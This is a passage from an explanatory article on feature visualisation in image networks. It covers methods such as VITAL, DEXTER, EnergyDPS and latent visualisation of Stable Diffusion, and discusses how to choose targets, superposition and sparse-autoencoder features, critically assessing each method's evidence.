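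For a neuron inside the network, the references are the photograph patches that activate it most. These patches also contain irrelevant material, such as grass around an animal's ear. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the neuron before sorting. It computes relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the neuron and divides that neuron's activation among earlier neurons according to their contributions. If a channel that responds to grass has an activation of 6 but a relevance of 0, the product is 0 and the grass does not enter the target.

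If a neuron responds to unrelated things, a single average target would mix them. Görgün and colleagues divide 1,000 patches into clusters and make one picture for each, much as *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* does. This separated burritos from dogs' bodies for one ResNet50 channel, and mattresses from racing cars for another.

### VITAL's scores and user studies

Görgün and colleagues made three pictures of every ImageNet class with each method. The table shows each method's FID (lower is better) and how often CLIP recognised the intended class, for ResNet50 and ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer.

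| Images | CLIP, ResNet50 | FID, ResNet50 | CLIP, ViT-L-16 | FID, ViT-L-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.1% | – | 64.8% | – |
| VITAL | 66.6% | 58.8 | 68.2% | 128.0 |
| DeepInversion | 29.9% | 35.8 | – | – |
| Plug-In Inversion | 17.5% | 241.5 | 15.7% | 274.3 |
| MACO | 12.9% | 360.7 | 3.9% | 371.5 |
| 1/f weights | 6.7% | 422.4 | 1.7% | 447.6 |

On ViT-L-16, CLIP recognised VITAL's pictures more often than real photographs. This result is plausible because an average over 50 references should be more typical of the class than most single photographs. DeepInversion has a better FID than VITAL on ResNet50, so FID and recognisability can rank methods differently. CLIP is also an imperfect substitute for human judges. Görgün and colleagues found MACO's pictures easier to read at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, but CLIP's score for them fell from 12.9% to 1.6%.

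VITAL takes about 40 seconds to make a class picture, including the time spent processing the references, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO and one to three minutes for DeepInversion. For a neuron inside the network, VITAL takes two to three minutes.

VITAL did best in all three parts of a study with 58 volunteers. In the first, participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each picture matched it. In the second, they rated how well pictures of inner neurons matched the photograph patches that activated those neurons most. In the third, they described class pictures in their own words, and a text encoder measured how close each description was to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 above MACO's and DeepInversion's.

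The second part favours VITAL, because VITAL had optimised its pictures to resemble such patches. The third is fairer, since participants had no label or photograph to guide them, but it tests only whether people recognise the class, which doesn't show that the network uses what they see.

Görgün and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice study with 42 people, modelled on an earlier experiment, and found smaller differences. For class outputs, participants answered correctly in 100% of cases with VITAL and DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the 1/f weights. For inner neurons, the figures were 95.2% with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the 1/f weights. The study covered only four classes and nine inner neurons.

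### Does VITAL show the network or the references?

In VITAL's standard loss, the class affects the picture only through the choice of reference photographs, because the loss does not include the activation of the class output. Given 50 photographs of beaches, the program should produce something like a beach even for a network with no beach output. The network still affects the picture, because its filters determine which properties of the photographs the program matches. But a picture that looks like the class is weak evidence about what the class output responds to.

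Görgün and colleagues varied the references for ResNet50:

| References | Recognised by ResNet50 | Recognised by CLIP | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images of the class | 99.9% | 66.6% | 58.8 |
| Test images of the class | 99.3% | 61.6% | 65.9 |
| 5 images from outside the class added | 100.0% | 61.0% | 72.7 |
| 10 added | 99.8% | 56.2% | 86.7 |
| 20 added | 99.9% | 47.3% | 113.3 |

The paper takes the results as a sign of stability, since even the pictures from corrupted references scored far better than MACO's. But the network and the class were the same in every row, so the decline must come from the photographs. Random photographs unrelated to the class gave incoherent pictures.

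The results with test images show that VITAL does not need the network's training photographs. The method also worked on CIFAR-10, where CLIP recognised 78.3% of its pictures and 85.5% of real images. Neither result resolves the objection, because the references were photographs of the right class in both cases. ResNet50 recognised nearly all the pictures, but this doesn't resolve it either, since the network should correctly label an image whose activations resemble those of the class in several layers.

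DeepInversion is less exposed to this problem because its stored statistics cover the whole training set. Any features that distinguish one class from another must therefore come from the network's class output. DeepInversion's pictures are harder to recognise than VITAL's, but they may be better evidence about that output.

A more direct check is to add relevance weights to VITAL's class pictures. The standard picture for the mushroom class "agaric" shows a whole mushroom. With relevance weights, mainly the cap and its colour remain, which suggests that the class output depends little on the stem. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how easily people can interpret a picture and how faithful it is to the network.

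VITAL uses these weights by default for inner neurons, where the evidence is stronger. For 90 neurons in ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared the generated pictures with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. VITAL's picture activated the neuron more strongly than the photograph did in about 56% of comparisons, compared with 31% for the 1/f weights and 26% for MACO. The neurons therefore respond about as strongly to VITAL's pictures as to these photographs, though a high activation doesn't show which parts of a picture cause it.

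## Image generators as priors and as networks to visualise

VITAL learns about a class from 50 photographs, whereas an image generator learns from a whole training set how to produce pictures that look like photographs. Researchers can use a generator to keep the search for a strongly activating image close to realistic pictures.

### Searching codes instead of pixels

Many generators turn a list of numbers, called a code, into an image. If G(h) is the image for the code h, the program can search for the best code instead of the best pixels:

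h* = argmax [a(G(h)) − λR(h)].

Nguyen and colleagues introduced this method in 2016 as Deep Generator Networks and explained it in their 2019 survey. They took the part of CaffeNet that turns an image into 4,096 activations and trained a generator to reconstruct the image from those activations. During training, a second network learned to distinguish the generator's images from real photographs, and the generator learned to make the two harder to tell apart.

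To visualise a unit, the program uses the generator to turn a code into an image, then runs the image through the network under study. It follows the gradient of the unit's activation back through both networks and changes only the code. A weak L2 penalty and limits on each number keep the code in a realistic range.

Let J be the matrix that records how each pixel value changes with each number in the code. A small step in h changes the image by about ηJJᵀ ∂a/∂x, which has the same form as a filtered gradient. A colour image of 227 × 227 pixels has 154,587 values, but J has only 4,096 columns, so a step can move the image in at most 4,096 independent directions. The generator therefore cannot produce most patterns of static. One number in the code can also affect a large part of the image, which makes it easier to draw one whole pepper instead of scattered pieces. Nguyen and colleagues judged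 the pictures to have more natural colours and more realistic overall structure than those from earlier methods.

The generator was trained on ImageNet, but it also worked for a network trained to recognise scenes. Judging by real images, one hidden unit of such a network seemed to detect television screens, but the generated images showed that it also responded to people on the screen. The method can also activate two units together. Activating "castle" and "candle" produced a castle on fire, and activating "piano" and "candle" produced a candle on a piano.

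### Adding noise to the search

The pictures for a unit varied little and resembled the nine photographs that activated it most. Plug and Play Generative Networks, from 2017, addressed this with a different update:

h ← h + ε₁ ∂log p(y|h)/∂h + ε₂ ∂log p(h)/∂h + noise.

Here p(y|h) is the probability that the network assigns to class y for the image G(h), and p(h) measures how typical the code h is. The first term moves the code towards the class, and the second moves it towards typical codes. The second term comes from a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from codes, because removing noise makes a code more typical. The added noise lets the search move between different pictures. With suitable step sizes, this procedure approximately samples from a distribution instead of converging on one peak.

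The update uses the logarithm of the class probability instead of the logit. Raising the logit for "hartebeest" also tends to raise the one for "impala", a similar antelope. If aⱼ is the logit of class j and pⱼ its probability, the gradient of log p_y is

∂a_y/∂x − Σ pⱼ ∂aⱼ/∂x,

which subtracts features that the class shares with its likely rivals. The gradient of the probability itself is p_y times this expression, so it almost vanishes at the start of a search, when p_y is tiny. This may be why earlier researchers got poor pictures when they maximised probabilities.

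### Optimising a prompt

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. In Stable Diffusion, a text prompt guides these steps. DiffExplainer, a method from 2024, leaves the diffusion model unchanged and optimises vectors that replace words in the prompt, until the generated images strongly activate the chosen unit. These vectors need not match any real words, so people can't read the resulting prompt.

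Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restricted the search to real words. Their method has four steps:

1. Put a sentence with blanks into BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, with some adjustable vectors in front of it.
2. Choose a word for each blank from BERT's scores, using a sampling method that lets a gradient through.
3. Generate an image from the completed sentence with Stable Diffusion.
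4. Run the image through the classifier and follow the gradient back to the adjustable vectors.

The gradient was often too weak after passing through so many networks. The program therefore also records which word has worked best on average in each blank, and trains the vectors to make BERT predict that word. In a test on 30 ImageNet classes, this raised the share of images that activated the intended class from 12% to 75%. Finding a prompt takes about ten minutes per class.

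Using just the class name as the prompt already gave 65%. For the 15 classes chosen for features of the object itself, DEXTER's prompts scored 88%, hardly better than the name's 86%. For the 15 chosen for incidental features, such as the background, DEXTER's prompts scored 63% and the name 43%. This makes sense, because a class name doesn't mention incidental features, but the results varied widely between classes. DiffExplainer scored 40%, but the test used captions of its images as prompts instead of its optimised vectors, so the score is weak evidence of how well DiffExplainer works.

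In one study, 100 participants compared generated images with heatmaps of the areas that mattered to the classifier. They more often matched DEXTER's images to the heatmaps by meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's by shape, texture and colour. This may be because words describe objects and settings better than fine textures.

This is a bigger problem inside a network, where many features have no obvious name. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* tried DEXTER on one feature of DINOv3. DEXTER's best image had an activation of 1.4, while other methods reached about 15.

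### The smallest departure from natural images

The same paper introduced EnergyDPS in May 2026. EnergyDPS needs no prompt, and it aims for a whole distribution of images instead of a single best one. Let p(x) be the distribution of natural images and s(x) the activation of a feature. Among all distributions q with an average activation of m, the researchers want the one closest to p. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

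KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)],

which is zero if q equals p and grows as q favours images that are rare under p. The closest distribution is

q_β(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x))/Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one and β is set so that the average activation is m. To see why, solve this for log p(x), which gives log q_β(x) − βs(x) + log Z, and substitute it into the divergence. For any q with an average activation of m,

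KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + βm − log Z.

The last two terms are the same for every such q, and the first is zero only when q equals q_β.

Suppose natural images come in three kinds. The table compares q_β with the distribution obtained by keeping only images whose activation is at least 1, as in a search for dataset examples. Both give an average activation of 1.1.

| Image | Activation | Natural share | Share with cut-off | Share under q_β |
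|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 0 | 90% | 0% | 29% |
| Faint pattern | 1 | 9% | 90% | 32% |
| Strong pattern | 2 | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| KL divergence from natural images | – | 0 | 2.30 | 1.51 |

Most images that pass the cut-off only just pass it. The distribution q_β contains more images with a strong pattern, yet stays closer to natural images. It also includes some images without the pattern, so a viewer may need several samples or a larger β.

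The equation also applies to prompts, which can produce only certain distributions. If such a distribution q has the same average activation as q_β, it is farther from natural images than q_β is, by KL(q‖q_β).

As β grows, q_β concentrates on the images with the highest activation. Activation maximisation with a penalty also searches for the peak of a distribution, with the penalty acting as a prior. In many dimensions, the peak can look nothing like a typical sample. For example, under the Gaussian prior behind L2 decay, almost every sample is static, but the most probable image has no noise.

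Images generated at several activation levels can also show more about a feature than the image that maximises it. For one DINOv3 feature, EnergyDPS generated green surfaces and line markings like those of a tennis court at lower activations. At higher activations, the images consistently contained a tennis ball and the surroundings varied more, so the maximum alone would suggest that the feature detects balls.

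### Adding the gradient at each denoising step

To draw from q_β, EnergyDPS changes the denoising steps of an ordinary diffusion model. At each step, the model estimates the direction in which the noisy image xᵢ becomes more probable. From this the program computes x̂₀, its current estimate of the finished image. It takes the usual denoising step and then adds

ζβ ∂s(x̂₀)/∂xᵢ,

where ζ is a step size. The extra term comes from the formula for q_β, since

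∂log q_β/∂x = ∂log p/∂x + β ∂s/∂x.

This is exact for a finished image but only approximate for a noisy one. Many finished images could have produced the same noisy image, and the exact correction is the gradient of log E[exp(βs(x₀))], where E averages over those finished images. EnergyDPS instead uses the activation of a single estimate, x̂₀, which is blurry early in the process. The program also departs from the formula by switching off the extra term whenever the activation passes a set limit. A separate network could learn the exact correction, but it would have to be retrained for every feature, and a layer can have thousands.

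EnergyDPS takes 96 seconds per image on one H100 graphics processor, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer.

### The test on DINOv3

The researchers tested 100 random features from a middle layer of a convolutional version of DINOv3. They tuned MACO, DiffExplainer and EnergyDPS to reach similar average activations, between 15.3 and 16.5. Four people and two AI models then saw four images per feature and method, without being told which method made them, and rated from 1 to 4 how clearly the images shared a concept.

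| Rater | EnergyDPS | MACO | DiffExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.90 | 2.77 | 1.77 |
| Person 2 | 2.31 | 1.97 | 1.85 |
| Person 3 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 2.24 |
| Person 4 | 2.73 | 2.31 | 1.31 |
| Published human average | 2.92 | 1.92 | 1.95 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.90 | 2.09 | 2.14 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 3.09 | 2.57 | 1.90 |

The published human averages match the scores of only the first three raters. With all four, the averages would be 2.88 for EnergyDPS, 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer. EnergyDPS came first with every rater, but the size of its lead is very uncertain, because its advantage over MACO was 0.13 points for one rater and 2.55 for another.

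The ratings measure whether the images share a clear concept, not whether the feature detects that concept. The similar activations help make the comparison fair, but they don't show what the feature detects either. In another experiment, the researchers guided the images towards both a feature and a caption about a great white shark. The feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the pictures' content changed greatly. Images that activate a feature almost equally can therefore suggest very different meanings.

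### Arranging codes by activation

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Visual Landscape*, build information about the unit into the prior itself. Their method, Vis-Lens, starts from CLIP's description of an image, a list of 1,024 numbers, and trains a variational autoencoder to compress and restore such lists. This kind of network normally uses one prior for all codes. In Vis-Lens, the prior for an image's code depends on r, the image's activation compared with the average. It is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of

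σ = λ/|r|,

centred on one point if r is positive and on another if r is negative. Doubling r halves the spread, so training pulls strongly activating images close to the first centre and strongly suppressing ones close to the second. Images with average activation can lie almost anywhere.

To make a picture, the program takes the code of any photograph, moves it towards one of the centres, converts it back into a CLIP description and passes that description to Stable Diffusion. This needs no optimisation for each picture, but the autoencoder must first be trained on the unit's responses to many images. The first centre therefore summarises images that already activate the unit, so the method is probably less likely than a gradient search to find something missing from the dataset.

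Most of the evidence concerns the human brain. Zhao and colleagues used brain scans of people looking at photographs, and a separate model predicted how seven brain regions would respond to the new pictures. They compared Vis-Lens with BrainACTIV, which moves CLIP descriptions along a straight line and reverses direction to lower the activation. Vis-Lens lowered the predicted activation in all seven regions, and BrainACTIV lowered it in three. At raising activation, Vis-Lens did better in three regions, worse in three and tied in one. For artificial networks, the comparison with BrainACTIV shows one unit from each of two networks, and Zhao and colleagues concede that the concept behind one of these units is ambiguous.

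### What comes from the generator?

In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that a powerful prior can produce misleading pictures, because a detail may come from the generator instead of the network being visualised. Their own generator may also be biased towards features that CaffeNet uses, because it was trained to produce images from CaffeNet's activations.

They answer that the generator can also draw unrealistic images if those activate the network strongly. They trained a version of CaffeNet on photographs with the colour channels in the wrong order, and the generated pictures had the same wrong colours, so the colours must have come from the network. But this shows only that the generator can depart from realistic colours, and it may be less flexible about shapes or scenes.

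Real photographs can provide a better check because they don't depend on the generator. When Nguyen and colleagues searched for images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch", they got branches without birds. They then edited the bird out of a real photograph, and the network still described a bird.

Carnemolla and colleagues started some of DEXTER's searches with misleading words, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and still got features of the right class. This suggests that the starting words matter little, but the images could still reflect Stable Diffusion's own associations. If that model usually draws tigers in long grass, the grass will appear whether or not the classifier uses it.

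The DEXTER paper also used the method's words to find groups of photographs on which a classifier might do badly, then trained a new classifier to do well on all groups. On a dataset of faces with few blond men, accuracy for the worst group was 91.3%, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training. The words were therefore useful on real photographs, even if the generated pictures contained irrelevant details.

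For EnergyDPS, the researchers replaced the ImageNet generator with one trained only on faces. One automatic score of image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, still above MACO's 0.42, and another hardly changed. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the images. The result also shows that such scores are poor measures of faithfulness, because a faces-only generator should be a poor choice for most of the features. Comparing the two generators' images of the same feature would be more informative, since anything that appeared in both would be more likely to come from the network being visualised.

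They also acknowledge that a prior based on natural images can miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network. A better generator of natural images would not solve this. For example, if a unit responds to faint static, a generator that never produces static will not reveal that response.

### Visualising a diffusion model

An image generator can also be the network under study. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* describes latent visualisation by optimisation (LVO), which the researchers applied to one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared the layer's raw channels with its sparse-autoencoder features.

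Stable Diffusion works on a latent, a compressed version of the image that a decoder turns into pixels. LVO optimises the latent directly because following the gradient through the decoder would be roughly ten times slower and add more checkerboard patterns. A feature can play different roles at different stages of denoising, so LVO counts how often the feature is among the 20 most active at each stage and makes separate pictures for up to three peaks in this count.

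At most stages, the model expects a partly noisy latent. Before each optimisation step, LVO can mix the latent z with fresh random noise ε in the proportions the model saw in training:

z_noisy = √ᾱ z + √(1 − ᾱ) ε,

where ᾱ falls from nearly 1 for an almost clean image towards 0 for pure noise. This noise matching had no consistent benefit. Of 12 channels and features, three looked better with it, three looked worse and six showed no clear difference. The researchers then tried both settings for each feature and kept the better picture.

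The starting image, made with the target feature turned up, mattered much more. Without it, all 12 searches ended in high-frequency noise. SAE features needed a strength setting ten times that of raw channels. At a low strength, one channel seemed to produce a house, but the same shape appeared for unrelated channels with the same random seed.

The final picture does not always depend on the starting image. For one SAE feature, the starting images had no consistent diagonal structure, but the optimised pictures showed strokes from top left to bottom right at every peak. The photographs and paintings that activated this feature most had no object in common but shared a diagonal composition. For another feature, LVO produced a human figure at two peaks, but at the third it produced plain images much like the starting ones, with an activation of only 1.8.

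Two of LVO's penalties are specific to latents. Most values in a latent lie between −3 and 3, and the decoder produces oversaturated colours outside this range. The range penalty averages the squared excess over 3, so a value of 4 contributes 1 and a value of 5 contributes 4. The moment penalty is

|mean(z)| + |sd(z) − 1|,

which keeps the mean of the latent near 0 and its standard deviation near 1. Neither penalty is aimed at static, since ordinary random noise already has these properties. LVO therefore still needs other regularisers, and the best choice differed between raw channels and SAE features:

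| Setting | Raw channels | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gradient smoothing | 0.5 | 0 |
| Range penalty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Moment penalty | 0 | 0.5 |
| Frequency filter on the gradient | on | on |
| Small random transformations | on | on |

A total variation weight of 0.5 made most raw channels clearer but began to wash out the SAE features. This may be partly because the same penalty has a larger relative effect when a feature's activation produces a weaker gradient. The moment penalty did not reliably improve raw channels. A moderate moment penalty did change the SAE feature from a crowd into cables, as strong transformations had. Different regularisers can therefore lead the search to the same, more readable peak.

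At the chosen step size, 100 steps gave clean pictures, but 1,000 or more brought back high-frequency patterns, so running the search for longer did not replace regularisation.

With these settings, raw channels mostly gave mixtures, such as eyes, noses, paws and feathers in one picture, while SAE features gave roses, cables and waterfall foam. The researchers chose the settings by eye, using six raw channels and six SAE features for most comparisons, and they don't report what share of all features gave clear pictures. In early layers of the same model, a much simpler version of the method gave clear geometric and colour patterns even for raw channels.

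## Choosing the layer and the unit to visualise

The difference between raw channels and SAE features in Stable Diffusion suggests that the choice of target can matter as much as the choice of regulariser. A viewer can check a picture of a class output against the class name, but units inside the network have no names, so the viewer has to infer from the picture what they represent.

### The possible targets

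Write a_c(p) for the activation of channel c at position p in some layer, and z_k for the logit of class k.

| Target | What the program maximises |
|---|---|
| One neuron | a_c(p) |
| One channel | average of a_c(p) over all positions |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | Σ a_c(p)² over all channels and positions |
| Class logit | z_k |
| Class probability | exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j) |
| Direction v | average of Σ v_c a_c(p) over all positions |

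Visualising a single neuron produces a pattern only in the patch of the image that the neuron takes input from. Visualising a whole channel tends to fill the image with copies of the pattern, because each extra copy raises the channel's average activation.

DeepDream optimises a whole layer rather than a single unit. The gradient of its objective is 2 Σ a_c(p) ∂a_c(p)/∂x, which weights each neuron's gradient by that neuron's current activation. If one neuron has an activation of 3 and another of 1, the first gets three times the weight, and the difference grows as optimisation continues. DeepDream programs usually start from a photograph, so they exaggerate whatever the layer already responds to in it. A cloud that faintly activates a dog detector gradually turns into a dog. Early layers add strokes and simple ornaments, while later layers add whole animals. The resulting image gives an impression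 of the layer but doesn't show which channel produced which part.

A direction is a weighted combination of channels, and a single channel is the special case with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. Scoring activations by their dot product with a direction v can favour large activations over ones that point more closely along v. With v = (1, 0), activations of (5, 5) score 5, while activations of (4, 0) score only 4 despite pointing exactly along v. Multiplying each score by the cosine of the angle between the activations and v reverses the order, since the scores become about 3.5 and 4.

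Researchers often find a direction for a concept by training a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate the activations of photographs with and without the concept. The direction may not represent the concept it is named after. For 148 kinds of object in ResNet50, *Probing the Probes* compared ordinary probes with probes that had never been trained on the object. The latter's "positive" examples were photographs that the ordinary probe had wrongly classified as containing the object. These probes were still right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two directions for the same object were also more alike (cosine similarity 0.62) than those for "sink" and "toilet" (0.44). A direction labelled "horse" could therefore owe much of its accuracy to fences and grass, and visualising the direction is one way to check.

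### Why the logit beats the probability

With only two classes, goose and bell pepper, the probability of "goose" is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(z_pepper − z_goose)),

which depends only on the difference between the logits.

| Goose logit | Pepper logit | Probability of "goose" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% |
| 2 | −3 | 99.3% |
| 5 | 3 | 88% |

A search that starts at the first row and maximises the probability can move to the second, which removes whatever resembled a pepper without adding anything that resembles a goose. Moving to the third row would more than double the goose logit but gain nothing in probability. A search that maximises the logit would move to the third row. With 1,000 classes, a search on the probability has 999 other logits it can lower.

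*Feature Visualization* reports that maximising logits gives better pictures than maximising probabilities, but mentions a second possible reason, that the softmax function is hard to optimise through. Maximising the logarithm of the probability avoids the very small gradient at the start of a search. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent trick and found it no better than using the raw probability. This is some evidence for the first explanation, though they leave the question open.

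With a strong image generator as a prior, however, probabilities work well, and they don't reward features that the class shares with its rivals.

### What appears with depth

The usual summary of convolutional networks is that early layers detect edges, and later ones detect textures, then parts of objects and whole objects. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is the best-studied case. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes units in the second convolutional layer that respond to changes in brightness, colour contrasts and short striped patterns. Three layers later, units respond to curves and boundaries, including boundaries with fur on one side. The channel for dog fur is in the next layer, mixed4a, and the channel for balls is near the end of the network, in mixed5a.

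Zhu and Cangelosi found a similar order in MobileNet, a small network with about 4 million weights. Its first three layers gave edges, gradients and fine textures. Layers 5 to 8 gave honeycombs, grids and spirals, and layers 9 to 12 gave fur, eyes and radial shapes like flowers or faces. In ResNet50V2, which is six times as large, the deeper layers gave more coherent shapes and clearer object parts.

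For the class outputs "ladybug", "monarch butterfly" and "pineapple", all the networks gave recognisable colours and textures, but MobileNet's pictures repeated the object many times. InceptionV3's were more coherent and colourful, and ResNet50V2's had sharper divisions between regions. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute these qualities to InceptionV3's filters of several sizes and ResNet50V2's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. These explanations are guesses, because they judged the pictures by eye and the networks also differ in size.

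They also suggest that repeated patterns in the middle and deep layers help the network recognise objects at different sizes and angles. A simpler explanation is that the objective is a channel's average, which increases when a pattern repeats, whatever the network uses the channel for. Even the class logits of these networks come from channel averages.

### Why deep targets are harder

Deeper units are harder to visualise partly because strides create a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which gets stronger with every layer that halves the image. With three-pixel filters of equal weights and a stride of two, the gradient differs between pixels by a factor of four after one layer, up to nine after two and up to 169 after five. InceptionV1 halves the image five times, though mostly by max pooling.

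Static also gains an advantage in deeper layers, because an aligned pattern excites a neuron more than a random one by a factor that grows as √n, where n is the number of input values. In AlexNet, the factor is 19 for a first-layer neuron, which takes in 363 values, and about 280 for a neuron in the last convolutional layer, which takes in 163 × 163 RGB pixels. This is only a rough guide, because deep neurons are not linear.

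The search may also fail to start. If a neuron's weighted sum is negative, its activation and gradient are both zero. If random noise activates a deep channel at 1% of positions, a search on a single neuron has a 99% chance of starting with no gradient. For a whole channel with 14 × 14 positions, the chance is about 14%, assuming the positions are independent. Channels are therefore easier targets than single neurons. Maximising the weighted sum itself, before the network replaces negative values with zero, avoids the problem.

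### Several units at once

The simplest way to visualise two units together is to maximise the sum of their activations. In *Feature Visualization*, combining a channel for black-and-white images with one for mosaics in this way gave a black-and-white mosaic. But if one unit can reach 50 and the other only 5, an image can come close to the maximum sum without activating the second. Dividing each activation by its typical size makes this less likely.

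To see how one unit's picture changes into another's, a program can maximise

(1 − t) a₁ + t a₂

for several values of t between 0 and 1. Separate runs would put the objects in different places. Olah and colleagues therefore added a small term that keeps activations in lower layers similar across the pictures, and let the pictures share some of their coordinates.

Visualising every combination this way is impractical. A layer with 500 channels has 124,750 pairs, and hundreds of channels can be active together. Random directions are a poor substitute, because Olah and colleagues found that they looked meaningful less often than single neurons did, though they still often did.

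Activation atlases visualise combinations of channel activations that real images produce. A program runs a large set of images through the network and records the activations of all channels at one position in each image. It arranges these lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar ones close together, and divides the map into a grid. For each cell, it averages the lists and visualises the average as a direction. The resulting small pictures change gradually across the map, for example from one kind of animal to another. Averaging can blend unrelated activations that fall in the same cell, and an atlas can't show combinations that are missing from the images.

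OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes an atlas that shows how a network tells frying pans from woks. Most of the differences were unsurprising, such as squarer shapes for frying pans and rounder, deeper ones for woks, but noodles also appeared on the wok side. When the researchers added noodles to the corner of a frying pan image, they fooled the network 45% of the time. Other attacks that people designed from the atlas worked up to 93% of the time. This is better evidence than a convincing picture, because the researchers used the atlas to make a prediction and then tested it on the network.

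Researchers can also place the pictures along a circuit, a group of units together with the weights that connect them. The connection between a channel and one in the next layer is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. These weights are hard to interpret without pictures of both channels. For example, a channel whose picture shows cars might have positive weights from a window detector in the upper half of the grid and from a wheel detector in the lower half, which means it detects windows above wheels. The weights come from the network, so researchers can use them to check the picture. If a car channel had no positive weights from channels that detect parts of cars, its picture would be suspect.

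The Circuits project tried to explain InceptionV1 in this way, but Gorton recounts that units with several unrelated meanings were a major obstacle. If a circuit runs through a unit that responds to both cats and cars, the weights alone don't show whether the next unit is using the cat response or the car response.

### Units with several meanings

Unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 became the standard example of a polysemantic neuron. *Feature Visualization* used a diversity term to produce images of cats, foxes and cars from it. Anthropic (2023) used a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts to argue that neurons are not natural units for people to study. A single optimised picture is especially misleading for such a neuron. It may show only the cat, leading the viewer to call the unit a cat detector, or it may blend the cat and car into something that resembles neither. Several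 pictures help, as they do with the facets of an ordinary unit, but the viewer still has to decide whether cats and cars are two versions of one thing.

The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of them. Here is a small example with two neurons and three patterns:

| Pattern | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 4) |
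|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Car | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Flower | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Both neurons are mixed, but the last column responds only to cats. An SAE feature has this form, a weighted sum of activations minus a threshold, with negative results set to zero. The program maximises it in the same way as a neuron, with backpropagation passing through the SAE into the network. One weakness is that a car and a flower together give activations of 3 and 4, exactly like a cat. This causes few errors if the two rarely occur together in photographs, but an optimised picture can contain both.

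Gorton trained SAEs on five early layers of InceptionV1. One neuron that earlier researchers could not classify split into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and striped patterns. The neuron for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and a fur detector. The SAEs also found detectors for curves at angles that no known neuron covered. Gorton confirmed this with drawn curves of many angles and sizes, so the finding doesn't depend on interpreting optimised images.

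Another neuron responded to curves in two very different orientations. The SAE gave a feature for each orientation and a third feature for both. With a stronger penalty on the number of active features, the third became weaker and the other two stronger, so the result depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses. Gorton presents these cases as examples, not as a systematic test.

SAE features can also be targets in specialised networks. In *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a convolutional network on over 100,000 microscope images of nerve cells grown from healthy people and Parkinson's patients. The network's channels often responded to several cell structures at once, but activation maximisation on SAE features gave recognisable structures, such as mitochondria and lysosomes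 clustered around the nucleus. The SAE used for these images left 72% of the variation in the activations unexplained. Classification from its features was nearly as accurate as from the original activations (88.2% against 90.3%), so the SAE kept most of what separates the classes. Clear pictures of its features may still leave out much of what the network represents.

### How readable are SAE features?

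*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a larger scale, with three types of SAE, three vision transformers and three sets of photographs. It used real images instead of optimised ones. For each feature, one model described the patches of ten strongly activating photographs. A language model inferred what the feature detects from the descriptions and activations for five of the photographs, then predicted the activations for the other five and for five random photographs. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

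| Type of SAE | Variation explained | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93–99% | 0.15–0.35 |
| TopK | 90–99% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | 89–99% | 0.28–0.43 |

All the SAEs reproduced the activations well, but their scores were low. Two of the types overlap almost completely in the first column but differ widely in the second. Other common measures of SAE quality did not predict the score either. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations accurately and still have features that are hard to describe, and such features are unlikely to give clear pictures.

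The low scores may be partly due to the method, as Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge. A short description of a patch loses visual detail, and a feature for a particular texture may be obvious in a picture but hard to put into words. In a small study with 16 people, the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's scores, but with only 14 images the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

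### Are neurons as mixed as they look?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers had misread the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata, who had helped to make the case for superposition, now describes the neuron as a detector of V shapes, such as a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. It also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. *I Can See Everything*, by thezvi, quotes Cammarata's count of more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

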